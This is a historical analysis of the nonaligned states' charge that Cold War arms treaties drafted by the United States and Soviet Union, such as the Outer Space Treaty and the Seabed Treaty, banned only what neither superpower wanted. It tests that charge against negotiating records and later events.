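# The charge that treaties drafted by the superpowers banned only what neither side wanted

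## What the charge says, who made it and how to test it

In the 1960s and 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union took the unusual step of agreeing on the texts of a series of arms treaties between themselves before offering them to all other states. Such a text is a joint draft, whether the two powers submitted it as one document or as two identical ones. The resulting treaties limited nuclear tests, banned some weapons from orbit and the seabed, outlawed biological weapons and prohibited certain ways of using the environment against an enemy.

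Many nonaligned states, those outside both Cold War alliances, accepted the treaties drafted by the superpowers while complaining about them. The sharpest critics were middle powers such as Sweden and Mexico, which had diplomatic and technical weight but no nuclear arsenals. They charged that the superpowers had given up only what neither wanted and had presented this as disarmament. Anyone could raise the same objection to limits on artificial intelligence drafted by the states that lead in it.

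The charge combines three claims. The first is that the ban is empty, because neither power wanted the banned thing. The second is that the treaty legitimizes what it leaves out, because forbidding a narrow slice makes the rest look lawful. The third is that negotiating it takes time from urgent matters, above all a ban on all nuclear tests. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a treaty might forbid something a general badly wanted and still waste a year that diplomats needed for something else.

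Marín Bosch, who took over Mexico's disarmament delegation in 1990, makes the bluntest claim that the treaties were empty. He writes in *México en las negociaciones de desarme* that the military powers seem to pick out the weapons that no longer serve them and then propose that everyone ban them. His one exception is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids nuclear weapons to all but five states. But he concedes a good deal in his fuller wording, where he says the powers had either already renounced what was banned or were ready to do so provided other countries bound themselves not to acquire it. A government that will give up a weapon only if its rivals do the same still has some use for it, or at least some fear of it, and disarmament ordinarily consists of trading such weapons away.

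The claim about legitimacy is partly a legal argument about whether a treaty permits what it does not mention, and partly a prediction about what governments will do. Mexico made the prediction late in 1976 in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security. It was criticising partial bans, which are treaties that prohibit some weapons, places, uses or degrees of harm and do not mention the rest. *Negotiating a treaty on environmental modification warfare* (Juda, 1978) quotes a speech in which Mexico's representative said that such bans had become an incentive to develop new methods of destruction below the forbidden threshold. As proof he cited the growth in nuclear tests after the 1963 treaty, which banned explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Testing did grow, but this is weak proof of an incentive, because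 the testing powers had perfected underground techniques before they signed, as Marín Bosch points out, and might have tested just as often without a treaty.

### The Geneva committee and its co-chairmen

Most of this bargaining took place in Geneva, in a negotiating body that was outside the United Nations but reported to the General Assembly. It opened on 15 March 1962 as the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, with five members from each alliance and eight nonaligned ones: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic. It became the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in 1969, when it grew to 26 members, and reached 31 in 1975. After further name changes, it took its present name, the Conference on Disarmament, in 1983 (Jonter and Rosengren, 2012, *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War*). This report calls it "the Geneva committee"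 throughout.

Until 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union were the permanent co-chairmen of the Geneva disarmament committee. By Marín Bosch's account, they decided everything from the agenda to the contents of the annual report. The chair at plenary meetings rotated among all the members, one meeting each, but he attributes this to a wish to appear democratic. France disliked the arrangement so much that it never took its seat.

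A joint draft normally went from private talks between the two powers to the committee, where other members could propose changes, and from there to the General Assembly for debate and endorsement. In 1963 the other members played an even smaller part. They discussed a test ban and put forward texts of their own, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished the treaty in Moscow that summer.

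The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1976) illustrates why a joint draft was so hard to reopen. The Soviet delegation explained the restrictive wording of that year's draft convention against environmental warfare as the product of harmonizing Soviet and American views, so any amendment would reopen a bargain between the two powers. Poland and East Germany preferred features of an earlier, purely Soviet draft, but both backed the joint one, Poland on the ground that nothing should complicate or delay agreement. There was also time pressure, because the General Assembly had asked for a finished text in 1976. Argentina protested that the Assembly had said "if possible" and had put other states' suggestions on an equal footing with the joint draft. But no state could avoid the need for agreement between the two powers, and Yugoslavia conceded that there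 could be no progress at all without it.

Changing the powers' terms was hard but possible. They first envisaged a Non-Proliferation Treaty in which other states would renounce nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy. Nonaligned members and some of the powers' own allies held out for obligations on both sides. They got an article committing the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race, along with review conferences every five years and an initial term of only 25 years. Jonter and Rosengren name Sweden as a main proponent of the disarmament commitments. The other states had bargaining power in this case because the treaty would do nothing without their signatures.

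Sweden argued in 1976 that a change in the co-chairmanship was long overdue, and proposed a bureau of four members, two of them nonaligned. The co-chairmanship ended after a special session of the General Assembly in 1978, but the complaints continued. Thorsson (1983), then Sweden's under-secretary for disarmament, wrote in *Negotiating Arms Limitation Agreements* that the two powers preferred secret bilateral talks and denied the committee the chance to negotiate the most important items on an agenda they had approved. If she is right, the co-chairmanship reflected the powers' control more than it created it.

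### Myrdal, García Robles and "a kind of conspiracy"

Alva Myrdal gave the charge its best-known form. She came to disarmament at sixty, after working in Swedish social policy, at the United Nations and UNESCO, and as ambassador to India. Sweden sent her to Geneva in 1962, and in 1967 she joined the cabinet with responsibility for disarmament, which she kept until 1973. The Nobel Prize's short official biography, *Alva Myrdal* (1983), describes her as the leader of the nonaligned group.

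Myrdal had raised these objections before her book appeared. During the non-proliferation talks in 1966, she asked why an "eleventh commandment" against carrying nuclear weapons should apply only to some. In *New Roads to Disarmament*, a paper she gave in Warsaw, Belgrade and Zagreb the following year, Myrdal (1967) compared the planned treaty with two measures that Sweden wanted more, a ban on all nuclear tests and a halt to the production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs). She argued that either measure would have stopped new nuclear powers from emerging and would also have bound the existing ones. The Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order* reprints the passage in which she called it a riddle that the great powers gave priority to "such an ineffective measure as a non-proliferation pledge".

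Myrdal developed the riddle into a thesis in *The Game of Disarmament*, published in January 1976. She wrote that the superpowers seem to struggle against each other but are in "a kind of conspiracy" (page xiii) and divide the job of saying no between them. In her view, they want to continue the arms race and trade minor concessions in bilateral talks, undisturbed by most other nations. Juda quotes the passage in an article about the Environmental Modification Convention, the treaty on environmental warfare signed in 1977. Myrdal based her general diagnosis on earlier treaties and did not witness that negotiation. The Soviet Union first proposed such a treaty in August 1974, a year after she had left her post, and the two superpowers submitted their identical drafts in 1975.

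Reviewers disputed the diagnosis. Kruzel (1978), reviewing *The Game of Disarmament*, granted it "a certain theological elegance" but thought the world was more complicated. He pointed out that the aims of arms control can conflict, since a policy that makes war less likely may also make it more destructive if it comes. A half-measure can therefore be an honest compromise between two worthwhile aims. He also accused Myrdal of setting aside the contrast between Soviet secrecy and American candour, which he thought limited what the two countries could agree on more than perhaps anything else did. This is a serious rival explanation for narrow treaties, since governments may ban only what they can verify. Kruzel did agree with Myrdal that nonaligned governments had deferred to the superpowers for too long.

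In a short and largely admiring review of *The Game of Disarmament*, Kirkus Reviews made the smaller complaint that the book alludes to the terms of arms treaties without explaining them. That is a real gap, because the charge is about what treaties leave out.

The history of the test-ban talks is probably Myrdal's best evidence. A former chief scientific adviser to the British prime minister Harold Macmillan, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1989, expected many people to think this history fully justified her charge. By his account, President Kennedy insisted on at least seven on-site inspections a year, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would allow only three, and both figures were arbitrary. Neither man would close the gap, so they agreed to a treaty that still allowed underground testing. Tests then became far more frequent than before.

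But his explanation differs from hers. He blames weapons designers, military chiefs and their friends in Congress, industry and the press, who he says were prepared to obstruct their own political leaders. If officials in Washington and Moscow each want to go on testing, they will arrive at much the same treaty as they would by conspiring. The charge requires only that neither government was willing to give up more, so the word "conspiracy" overstates it.

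Alfonso García Robles, a Mexican lawyer and career diplomat who shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize with Myrdal, could point to an alternative to treaties drafted by the superpowers. He presided over the negotiation of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which the states of Latin America wrote themselves. Signed on 14 February 1967, it made the region a zone free of nuclear weapons. He worked closely with Myrdal in the nonaligned group, and year after year he put a resolution before the General Assembly calling for an end to all nuclear tests. The Nobel Prize's *Alfonso García Robles* lists him as Mexico's representative at the United Nations from 1971 to 1975, foreign minister in 1975–76 and permanent representative in Geneva from 1977. He was therefore the minister in charge of the policy when Mexico attacked the environmental draft in 1976, though the words in the record are his delegation's.

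### What the committee did not do in 1976

The complaint about lost time that year concerned two specific tasks. The General Assembly had urged the Geneva committee to give "the highest priority" to a comprehensive test ban and to continue work on chemical weapons as a matter of high priority. It had also asked for the text on environmental warfare, which means manipulating rainfall or other natural processes as a weapon. Of the three, the committee produced only the environmental text.

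Mexico said it was difficult to understand why the committee had concentrated on environmental warfare while totally ignoring the items of highest priority. At the end of the session, it added that the agreed changes to the joint draft were "merely cosmetic". Nigeria doubted that the subject deserved high priority, and Argentina would have preferred to take up more important matters that had been on the agenda for years. Brazil deplored work on side issues while the central ones waited, but said it would welcome the convention. Egypt shared Nigeria's doubt but thought the subject might get the committee's work moving again.

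"Totally ignoring" was an exaggeration. In July, on a Swedish proposal, the committee set up a group of scientists to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations that could detect and identify underground explosions. Detecting and identifying them is the main technical problem in policing a test ban. But under its terms of reference, as the United Nations report gives them, the group was not allowed to judge whether such a network would be adequate for that purpose. For environmental warfare, by contrast, the committee set up a working group to negotiate a treaty text.

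The United States replied that the committee must not take an all-or-nothing approach but should build on each achievement and turn to other questions that were ready for action. Poland called a step-by-step approach the only practical and effective way to general disarmament, and West Germany took a similar position. The Soviet delegation said that the first half of the 1970s had been the most productive period since the war.

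To support the claim of diversion, a critic has to show both that the committee neglected its agenda and that there is some reason to think the two powers would have negotiated a test ban without the environmental treaty. Mexico itself blamed the two powers' lack of political will, which more free time in the committee would not have changed. Marín Bosch's version of the claim avoids this problem. He writes that the two powers had moved their serious bargaining into bilateral talks on strategic arms and lost interest in the committee, so they devised a pointless treaty to keep the other delegations occupied. On this account, the others lost leverage more than time, because a committee that has produced a treaty is harder to accuse of failure. Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia did argue that an agreed draft would raise the committee's prestige. But Marín Bosch's only evidence for the motive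 is the sequence of events.

The step-by-step defence also has a weakness, because it promises a next step. The preamble to the 1963 treaty included the aim of ending all nuclear test explosions for all time. During the Senate debate on ratification, the Republican leader Everett Dirksen said he would not want his tombstone to record that he had known what happened at Hiroshima and had not taken a first step. Twenty years later, Thorsson wrote, nobody had yet taken it. Governments did not conclude a comprehensive test ban treaty until 1996.

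### Four tests

Motives are hard to prove, as the argument over Myrdal's word shows. It is easier to find out what governments did, so the charge can be tested by asking of each treaty what they gave up, what they kept, what they conceded to others and what they did next.

1. Wanted: did either power want what the treaty forbids? The charge gains if neither had a serious programme or plan, and loses if one of them gave up something its armed forces wished to keep. A preventive ban, which states agree before the weapon exists in usable form, needs some care here, because it will nearly always look like the surrender of something nobody wanted.

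2. Scope: what did the text leave free, and at whose wish? Gaps that match the two powers' own arsenals, and that they defended against amendment, support the charge. Gaps that other states asked for, or that follow from what inspectors could check, weaken it.

3. Influence: what did other states manage to change? If they altered only the wording, the charge stands, but new obligations on the powers themselves, of the kind the nonaligned states won in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, count against it.

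4. Aftermath: what happened afterwards? The charge gains if the powers went on to build or use what the text had left free and never took the next step they had promised. It loses if later agreements widened the ban, or if the ban held once somebody had a reason to break it.

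## The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the weapons it left free

The Outer Space Treaty seems at first to support the critics. It opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and took effect that October. It covers much more than arms, including every state's right to explore space and a ban on claiming territory there. Article IV, which contains its rules on weapons, bans nuclear bombs from orbit, where neither superpower had stationed any, but does not prohibit the military satellites that both were already flying.

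The treaty's text came from the Legal Subcommittee of the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which had 28 member states and was separate from the disarmament committee in Geneva. The subcommittee met there in the summer of 1966. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted rival drafts. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the United States soon agreed to cover all of outer space. The two powers settled their last dispute over Article IV in private that autumn, when the Americans accepted a ban on military "installations" on celestial bodies and the Soviet side accepted the use of military equipment there for peaceful work.

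### What Article IV forbids

Article IV has one rule for weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space and a much stricter one for the Moon. Under the first, the parties to *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* (United Nations, 1967) undertake not to place objects carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install such weapons on celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other manner. The last prohibition would cover a bomb circling the Sun. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 borrowed this approach.

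The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction. *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* (Arms Control Association) says most readers take the phrase to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also says that ballistic missiles remain lawful, even with nuclear warheads. An intercontinental missile spends much of its flight in space, but it is not placed in orbit or stationed there.

*Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (United Nations, 1966), the catalogue entry for the General Assembly resolution that endorsed the treaty, includes a correction to Article IV that changes "or station weapons in outer space" to "or station such weapons in outer space". Without "such", the sentence would have banned stationing any kind of weapon in space.

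The treaty allows only peaceful activity on the Moon and other celestial bodies. States may not build military bases, installations or fortifications there, test any weapon or hold manoeuvres, although soldiers may take part in peaceful work. The parties must also open their stations there to one another on a reciprocal basis. None of these rules applies to the space around the Earth where satellites orbit. A state may therefore put a gun or a non-nuclear missile into orbit, test it there and use satellites to spy or to direct its forces.

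It is hard to read the treaty as a ban on all weapons in space, because several delegations asked for such a ban during the negotiations and failed to get it. The Arms Control Association reports that some analysts do read it that way because it refers so often to peaceful purposes.

### What the other delegations asked for

India put the case most strongly. On 4 August 1966, the last day of the Geneva session, its delegate Krishna Rao said that the whole treaty would be meaningless unless it reserved outer space exclusively for peaceful purposes and prohibited military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966) also records his worry that the peaceful-purposes rule lacked the phrase "outer space, including the moon and other celestial bodies", which most of the treaty used. A reader could therefore infer a "legal licence"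 to use the rest of space for other ends, which India thought would contradict customary law.

Austria associated itself with India, and Japan, Brazil, Mexico and Iran asked for the same extension. Iran supplied the sentence it wanted. Hungary, a Soviet ally, also endorsed India's remarks, so the demand was not confined to the nonaligned states. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventieth Meeting* (1966) records that the United Arab Republic had complained the day before that the session had failed to establish the principle of purely peaceful use.

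The two powers spent much of that week arguing about the Moon. Arthur Goldberg, for the United States, wanted free access to stations there, while the Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, wanted states to agree on the dates of visits in advance. Goldberg said the ban on weapons of mass destruction would help prevent the arms race from spreading to outer space, but this did not address the concerns of a delegation worried about other weapons.

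The Soviet Union's answer was to wait. Dembling and Arons (1967), in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, quote the Soviet delegate as saying that some questions would remain after the treaty, "particularly the use of outer space for exclusively peaceful purposes". Dembling and Arons, lawyers at the American space agency NASA, explain that the treaty omitted this requirement because both powers had already launched military satellites, and banning them would have raised controversial issues that belonged to the disarmament talks. They present the narrower text as the practical way to get a treaty quickly.

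The gap therefore matched what the two powers were doing in space, although they had not always agreed about it. A Soviet draft of 1963 on the return of spacecraft would have denied return to any vehicle found to carry devices for collecting intelligence in another state's territory. A memorandum released half a century later by the NRO (2015), which runs American spy satellites, describes the draft.

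There was also a respectable reason to protect spy satellites. A few years later, each superpower relied on them to count the other's missiles, and the strategic arms agreements of the 1970s would hardly have been possible without them. A ban on all military activity in orbit might have done arms control more harm than good. But that doesn't justify leaving out a ban on all weapons in orbit, which could have still allowed spy satellites.

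The argument resumed in New York on 17 December 1966, when the First Committee took up the finished text. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1493rd Meeting* (1966), India said that space should be reserved for peaceful purposes now, before anyone had put armaments there. It also complained that some delegations took "peaceful" to mean only "non-aggressive", which would allow a good deal of military activity. Ceylon asked the powers to explain the omissions and said that the treaty's usefulness would be doubtful if it licensed military activities. Ceylon was mistaken in thinking that this licence might extend to the Moon, which is a celestial body and is named in the stricter rule.

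Kenya had reservations about the omission, Belgium said the task was unfinished, and Sweden remarked that the article did not fully demilitarize space. García Robles, speaking for Mexico, proposed extending the bans on bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres to all of outer space when the time came to amend the treaty. Nobody insisted on making the change immediately, and the committee approved the treaty unanimously. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote two days later.

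García Robles had another reason to be pleased with the text, because some of it came from Mexico. In 1963 Mexico gave the Geneva committee a draft treaty that would have banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit or stationing them in space. That autumn it also introduced Resolution 1884, in which the General Assembly called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. Article IV turned that call into law in nearly the same words. This complicates the charge a good deal, because the superpowers did not devise the ban on orbital bombs to distract everyone else, and Mexico's own draft had also been limited to nuclear weapons.

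The Soviet draft had promised in its preamble that space exploration would benefit countries whatever their level of development, and the developing countries got this promise moved into a binding article. The change had little effect on the superpowers. Goldberg told the US Senate that the article was a statement of general goals, and the Foreign Relations Committee recorded its understanding that the United States would continue to decide how to share the results of its space activities.

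### Whether either power wanted bombs in orbit

People had feared a bomb in orbit since the first Sputnik in 1957, and the US Air Force studied the idea seriously. But an orbiting bomb passes over its target only at times set by its orbit, it needs a braking rocket to come down, and its owner must keep control of a nuclear weapon that nobody can easily reach or repair. A missile in a silo is cheaper and more accurate, and a crew can fire it at any moment.

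In September 1962 the US deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that either country could put thermonuclear weapons in orbit but that doing so was not a rational strategy for the foreseeable future. He said the United States had no programme to do it. A year later, resolution 1884 welcomed statements by both powers that they did not intend to station nuclear weapons in space. When they negotiated Article IV, they gave up something both had already disclaimed.

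The superpowers' willingness to drop verification also suggests that neither wanted the weapons they banned. When President Eisenhower proposed a ban to the General Assembly in 1960, he wanted the United Nations to verify it by checking every launch. The treaty provides for visits to stations on the Moon but not for inspection of launches or satellites. Kruzel's explanation that treaties are narrow because governments ban only what they can verify does not fit well here, since the powers accepted a ban on orbiting bombs that nobody could properly check. Conventional weapons in orbit would have been harder to define, since any satellite that can steer can ram another, but not obviously harder to inspect.

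The Soviet Union did want something very close to the forbidden weapon. Its fractional orbital bombardment system was a missile that put its warhead into a low orbit, roughly 150 kilometres up, instead of sending it high over the Arctic towards the American radars. A braking rocket would bring the warhead down before it had completed an orbit. Because the warhead flew low and could take any route, including the long one over the South Pole, the Americans might have had very little warning.

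The Soviet Union tested its Fractional Orbital Bombardment System throughout the negotiations. One test took place two days before the treaty opened for signature, and two more followed within three weeks of its entry into force. The US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, revealed the programme on 3 November 1967 and himself argued that it did not violate the treaty, because the warhead would not complete a full orbit.

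It was generous to read Article IV as allowing a weapon that came down before completing a full orbit. An object moving at orbital speed is in orbit even if it is brought down early, and Article IV does not specify a minimum number of circuits. A sounder defence of the Soviet tests is that they carried no nuclear warheads, and that the Soviet Union would have launched real ones only in a nuclear war, when a treaty about space would have mattered little. Either way, the Soviet Union kept the orbital weapon that its forces wanted and gave up the option of leaving bombs in orbit in peacetime.

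The Soviet Union deployed the system at 18 launchers. In 1979 the two powers agreed to ban it in SALT II, a treaty on strategic arms. The United States never ratified that treaty, but the Soviet Union had retired the missiles by 1983. The agreement to ban the system came twelve years after the Outer Space Treaty, and the two powers negotiated it between themselves.

### Anti-satellite weapons and interceptors in orbit

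India's warning about putting off the rest of the problem turned out to be largely right. The United States already had nuclear-armed missiles on Johnston Island in the Pacific for use against satellites, which Article IV allowed because the missiles were based on the ground. From 1968 the Soviet Union tested a satellite that could approach another and destroy it with a conventional explosive. In the mid-1970s it fired a cannon from a military space station, Salyut 3. The United States, China, India and Russia have each since destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile, most recently Russia in 2021.

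In 1966 India asked for a ban on testing any type of weapon in outer space. When it tested an anti-satellite weapon in March 2019, its foreign ministry pointed out that the treaty prohibits only weapons of mass destruction there, not ordinary weapons. This is close to the "licence" that Krishna Rao had feared. The treaty did not necessarily cause the test, since China's test of 2007 gave India a more obvious motive, but the Indian government did use the gap as a justification.

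Interceptors in orbit are the largest project that the gap in Article IV now allows. These satellites carry small missiles to hit an enemy's missile soon after launch, and Article IV does not cover them because they have no nuclear warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying space-based missile defences until the United States withdrew from it in 2002. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the development and deployment of such interceptors as part of the missile shield he later named Golden Dome. The US Space Force awarded the first prototype contracts that November, and at the start of 2026 no treaty prohibited the plan.

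### The suspected Russian weapon

In 2024 the United States alleged that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear device. The suspected targets were other satellites rather than cities, a use of the banned weapon that had mattered little in 1967. An American nuclear test 400 kilometres up had damaged several satellites in 1962, when few were in orbit. By 2024 there were thousands, and Ukraine's army depended on some of them in its war against Russia. President Putin denied the allegation and said that Russia opposed nuclear weapons in space.

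On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan put a resolution to the UN Security Council. It affirmed the duty to comply with Article IV and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. The call would have gone beyond the treaty, because Article IV bans placing such weapons in orbit but not building them. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

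The ban proved more useful that spring than it had seemed in 1967. Without it, the United States could have called the suspected weapon dangerous but not illegal, and Russia could have defended it as India had defended its missile. Instead, Russia denied having any such plan. The powers had given up almost nothing when they agreed to the ban, so its later value suggests that a preventive ban can become useful even if it restricts little at first. How useful is uncertain, because nobody has the right to inspect a Russian satellite before launch, and any party can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

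Before the vote, Russia and China proposed an amendment calling for a ban on all weapons in outer space, much as India, Mexico and the others had in 1966. Because the 1967 treaty had not banned them all, Russia could also present the American text as a half-measure. The amendment failed, with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention.

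## The Seabed Treaty of 1971 and its limit to weapons of mass destruction

The Seabed Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from a coast. It opened for signature on 11 February 1971 and took effect in May 1972. Like Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, it does not ban any other weapons. But this time one of the superpowers had proposed a much wider ban, and American government papers released since then explain fairly well what became of it.

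Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, raised the subject of the seabed in August 1967. Engineers were learning to work at greater depths, and governments were becoming interested in the resources of the ocean floor. *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a fear that states would also build military installations there, including some that could launch nuclear weapons. The General Assembly set up a committee on peaceful uses of the seabed, and the military questions went to the disarmament committee in Geneva.

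### Two drafts and a narrow treaty

The Soviet Union presented its draft on 18 March 1969, and the United States presented its own on 22 May.

| | Soviet draft, March 1969 | American draft, May 1969 | Treaty, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | All military use of the seabed | Fixed weapons of mass destruction and their fixed launchers | Weapons of mass destruction and facilities designed for them |
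| Where the ban begins | 12 miles from the coast | 3 miles from the coast | 12 miles from the coast, with partial cover closer in |
| How states check | All installations open to parties that open their own | Observation from outside, then consultation | Observation, consultation, and inspection if the parties agree |

The American delegate, Adrian Fisher, defended the narrower ban by arguing that states had used the sea for military action since almost the beginning of history. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1969), he called total demilitarization of the seabed "scarcely practical or attainable". More concretely, the United States also objected that the Soviet draft would have outlawed the American listening devices fixed to the ocean floor to track submarines, which Washington considered essential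 to its defence. The State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) instructed American diplomats to reassure allies that the ban would not affect "such vital on-going activities as surveillance or deployment of missile submarines".

On 19 August the Soviet Union offered to accept the narrower ban if the United States accepted a 12-mile zone. Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, urged his government to take the offer. In *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, Smith (1969) wrote that the Soviets had "given up a strong propaganda advantage over us". He warned that if the United States delayed, they might reconsider accepting "our narrow seabeds approach" and return to the "propagandistically rewarding stance" of demanding complete demilitarization.

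So it was the United States that wanted the narrow scope, and the Soviet Union dropped its objection within five months. It is hard to tell whether the Soviet Union had ever meant its first proposal. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, noted that April that the United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other nation, and that the Soviets were believed to have little or nothing there. A ban on all military use would therefore have made the United States give up a working system, while the Soviet Union would have given up very little. The Soviet government may have wanted such a treaty for that reason.

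Another of Smith's arguments for speed was that the Geneva committee "needs evidence of success". Otherwise, he wrote, "the impatient and excluded majority in the United Nations" might challenge a forum with limited membership and "US/Soviet control". Marín Bosch could only infer such a motive behind the environmental treaty, but Smith's paper is direct evidence of one behind the seabed treaty, though he was trying to persuade colleagues and gave several other reasons.

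### What stayed lawful

Missile submarines were the most important thing the treaty left out. James Leonard, presenting the joint draft for the United States on 7 October 1969, said that a submarine counted as a ship and could anchor or rest on the bottom without violating the ban. The American navy then had 41 submarines carrying 656 nuclear missiles. A moving submarine is much harder to find than a fixed launcher, so the two powers kept the better way of hiding nuclear weapons under the sea.

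Listening arrays, ordinary mines and non-nuclear missiles also remained lawful. In the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969), however, Leonard explained that the ban covered nuclear mines anchored to the seabed, and launchers designed for nuclear weapons even if they could also fire conventional ones. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, although Britain's minister for disarmament, Lord Chalfont, wanted a clearer definition. He pointed out that some people might apply the phrase to a mine that sank a ship and drowned a thousand passengers.

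A coastal state may also put nuclear weapons on the seabed within its own 12-mile zone. Many countries claimed only three miles of territorial water, and Poland observed that a foreign power might read the first joint draft as allowing it to place nuclear weapons between three and twelve miles off their coasts. Article I of the final text, which Archivio Disarmo's *Trattato sulla proibizione della dislocazione di armi nucleari* reprints in English, rules out that reading by exempting only the coastal state there. The ban does not apply at all under territorial waters, so an ally can place weapons there with the coastal state's consent. The United States had wanted to keep that option open for NATO.

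Some other governments wanted these exceptions too. Italy asked for a statement that a coastal state could let third countries set up military installations in its zone. It also said it accepted the 12-mile limit only because the ban was confined to weapons of mass destruction, and would have to reconsider if the ban were widened. The Netherlands agreed that a wider ban might need different boundaries. But Japan would have preferred a ban that ran all the way to the shore.

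The Soviet Union widened the ban in the American text in one respect, by removing the word "fixed". The American armed forces had wanted that word because it would have left them free to build mobile systems, including vehicles that crawl along the bottom. Smith expected little support for an effort to permit these "bottom crawlers". The State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969) authorized American diplomats to tell allies, but only if asked, that the exemption for submersibles did not cover vehicles that can move only in contact with the seabed. Chalfont and the Brazilian delegate asked about such vehicles in October.

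### Whether anyone wanted nuclear weapons on the seabed

American officials had argued privately about a seabed weapons ban for more than a year before their government presented a draft. *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*, in the State Department's historical series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, gives the minutes of a discussion among senior officials on 14 May 1968. The arms control agency had proposed a ban on fixing weapons of mass destruction to the seabed. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked his colleagues to think about the problems they might face in 20 years. He said that Soviet weapons were improving and that the ocean floor could become a desirable place for American strategic weapons.

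When asked what the Defense Department had in mind, Wheeler named four systems. ULM was a mobile submarine platform for intercontinental missiles, and Turtle was a vehicle that would crawl or sit on the seabed. Sinbad was a three-section submersible whose middle section would stay on station while the end sections provided transport and support. Rocksite consisted of tunnels for missiles in capsules. None of the four was in the department's five-year programme.

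Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought that putting missiles on the seabed would be futile and very expensive. The president's science adviser, Donald Hornig, said the deep ocean was not an attractive place for strategic weapons at the time, and he worried about theft and accidental triggering. Another official recalled that one small research submarine had cost $60 million. But Paul Nitze, the deputy secretary of defense, saw a strategic reason to keep the option, because the Soviet Union had more land to spread its missiles across, while the United States had better access to the sea.

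Three weeks later, Nitze (1968), in *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense*, enclosed a memorandum that set out what the officials had agreed. The ban would not prohibit any weapon in the department's current or projected plans, and most fixed seabed systems would cost more than submarines or land-based missiles. The Joint Chiefs opposed the ban anyway, partly because they doubted that anyone could detect violations in time. They opposed it again under President Nixon, in a paper that Ware (1969) forwarded to his superior with *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*. The paper argued that the treaty would favour the Soviet Union and had "a potential for grave harm". The Chiefs were concerned about the risk to possible future programmes, since the treaty affected no current ones.

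The first test, whether either power wanted what the treaty forbids, therefore gives a mixed result. The Joint Chiefs had no weapon to lose, and military staffs rarely like giving up options. But they fought this treaty under two presidents and lost. The Pentagon, by contrast, had publicly disowned bombs in orbit years before the Outer Space Treaty. Marín Bosch's remark that the powers ban weapons that no longer serve them does not quite fit the Seabed Treaty, because the weapons it banned had never been of use to anyone.

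ULM, the mobile platform on Wheeler's list, developed into the Trident missile submarine, which the treaty allows. Seabed missiles came up again in December 1980, when the Defense Department published a review of some thirty ways to base its new MX missile. One of them, Orca, would have anchored missiles to the ocean floor in capsules that would float up and fire on a signal. The capsules would have broken the treaty if placed more than 12 miles out. Orca's inclusion suggests that Wheeler was right to expect planners to look at the seabed again, but it is little evidence that the department wanted missiles there, because the same review also considered carrying them in airships.

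### Objections to the scope

Sweden led the campaign for a wider treaty. On 14 October 1969 its delegate Edelstam reminded the Geneva committee that the great majority of delegations had favoured complete demilitarization of the seabed. He accepted that this was out of reach for the moment and that any limit on the nuclear arms race deserved support. But he said Sweden knew from experience that a partial treaty did not lead to a complete one, and that people might even take it to legitimize whatever it did not expressly forbid.

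The joint draft promised further negotiations only in its preamble, which creates no separate obligation. In working paper CCD/271, Sweden proposed an article binding the parties to negotiate in good faith on "a more comprehensive prohibition" of military use. India also asked for a precise commitment. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland supported the Swedish article, although the Soviet Union had co-written the draft. Their support was perhaps less bold than it seems, because the broader ban Sweden wanted was closer to the original Soviet proposal.

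Mongolia and Pakistan joined the debate on 23 October. In the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Forty-Fifth Meeting* (1969), the Mongolian delegate admitted that a country so far from any coast might sound like "a roof-dweller" on the subject. He argued that demilitarizing the seabed was mainly preventive, so it lacked the accumulated difficulties of other disarmament problems, and the main powers could have agreed on it without great difficulty if they had wanted to. Pakistan wanted to ban all military uses of the seabed except purely defensive installations.

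Other delegates objected to the way the two powers had written the draft. Brazil's Frazão said on 21 October that many people wondered whether the draft was part of a pattern of purely bilateral bargaining, which would explain why smaller states' interests had received so little attention. In February 1970 Morocco's delegate complained that the discussion sometimes seemed to be about where to place weapons of mass destruction, when it should have been about stopping the race to acquire them.

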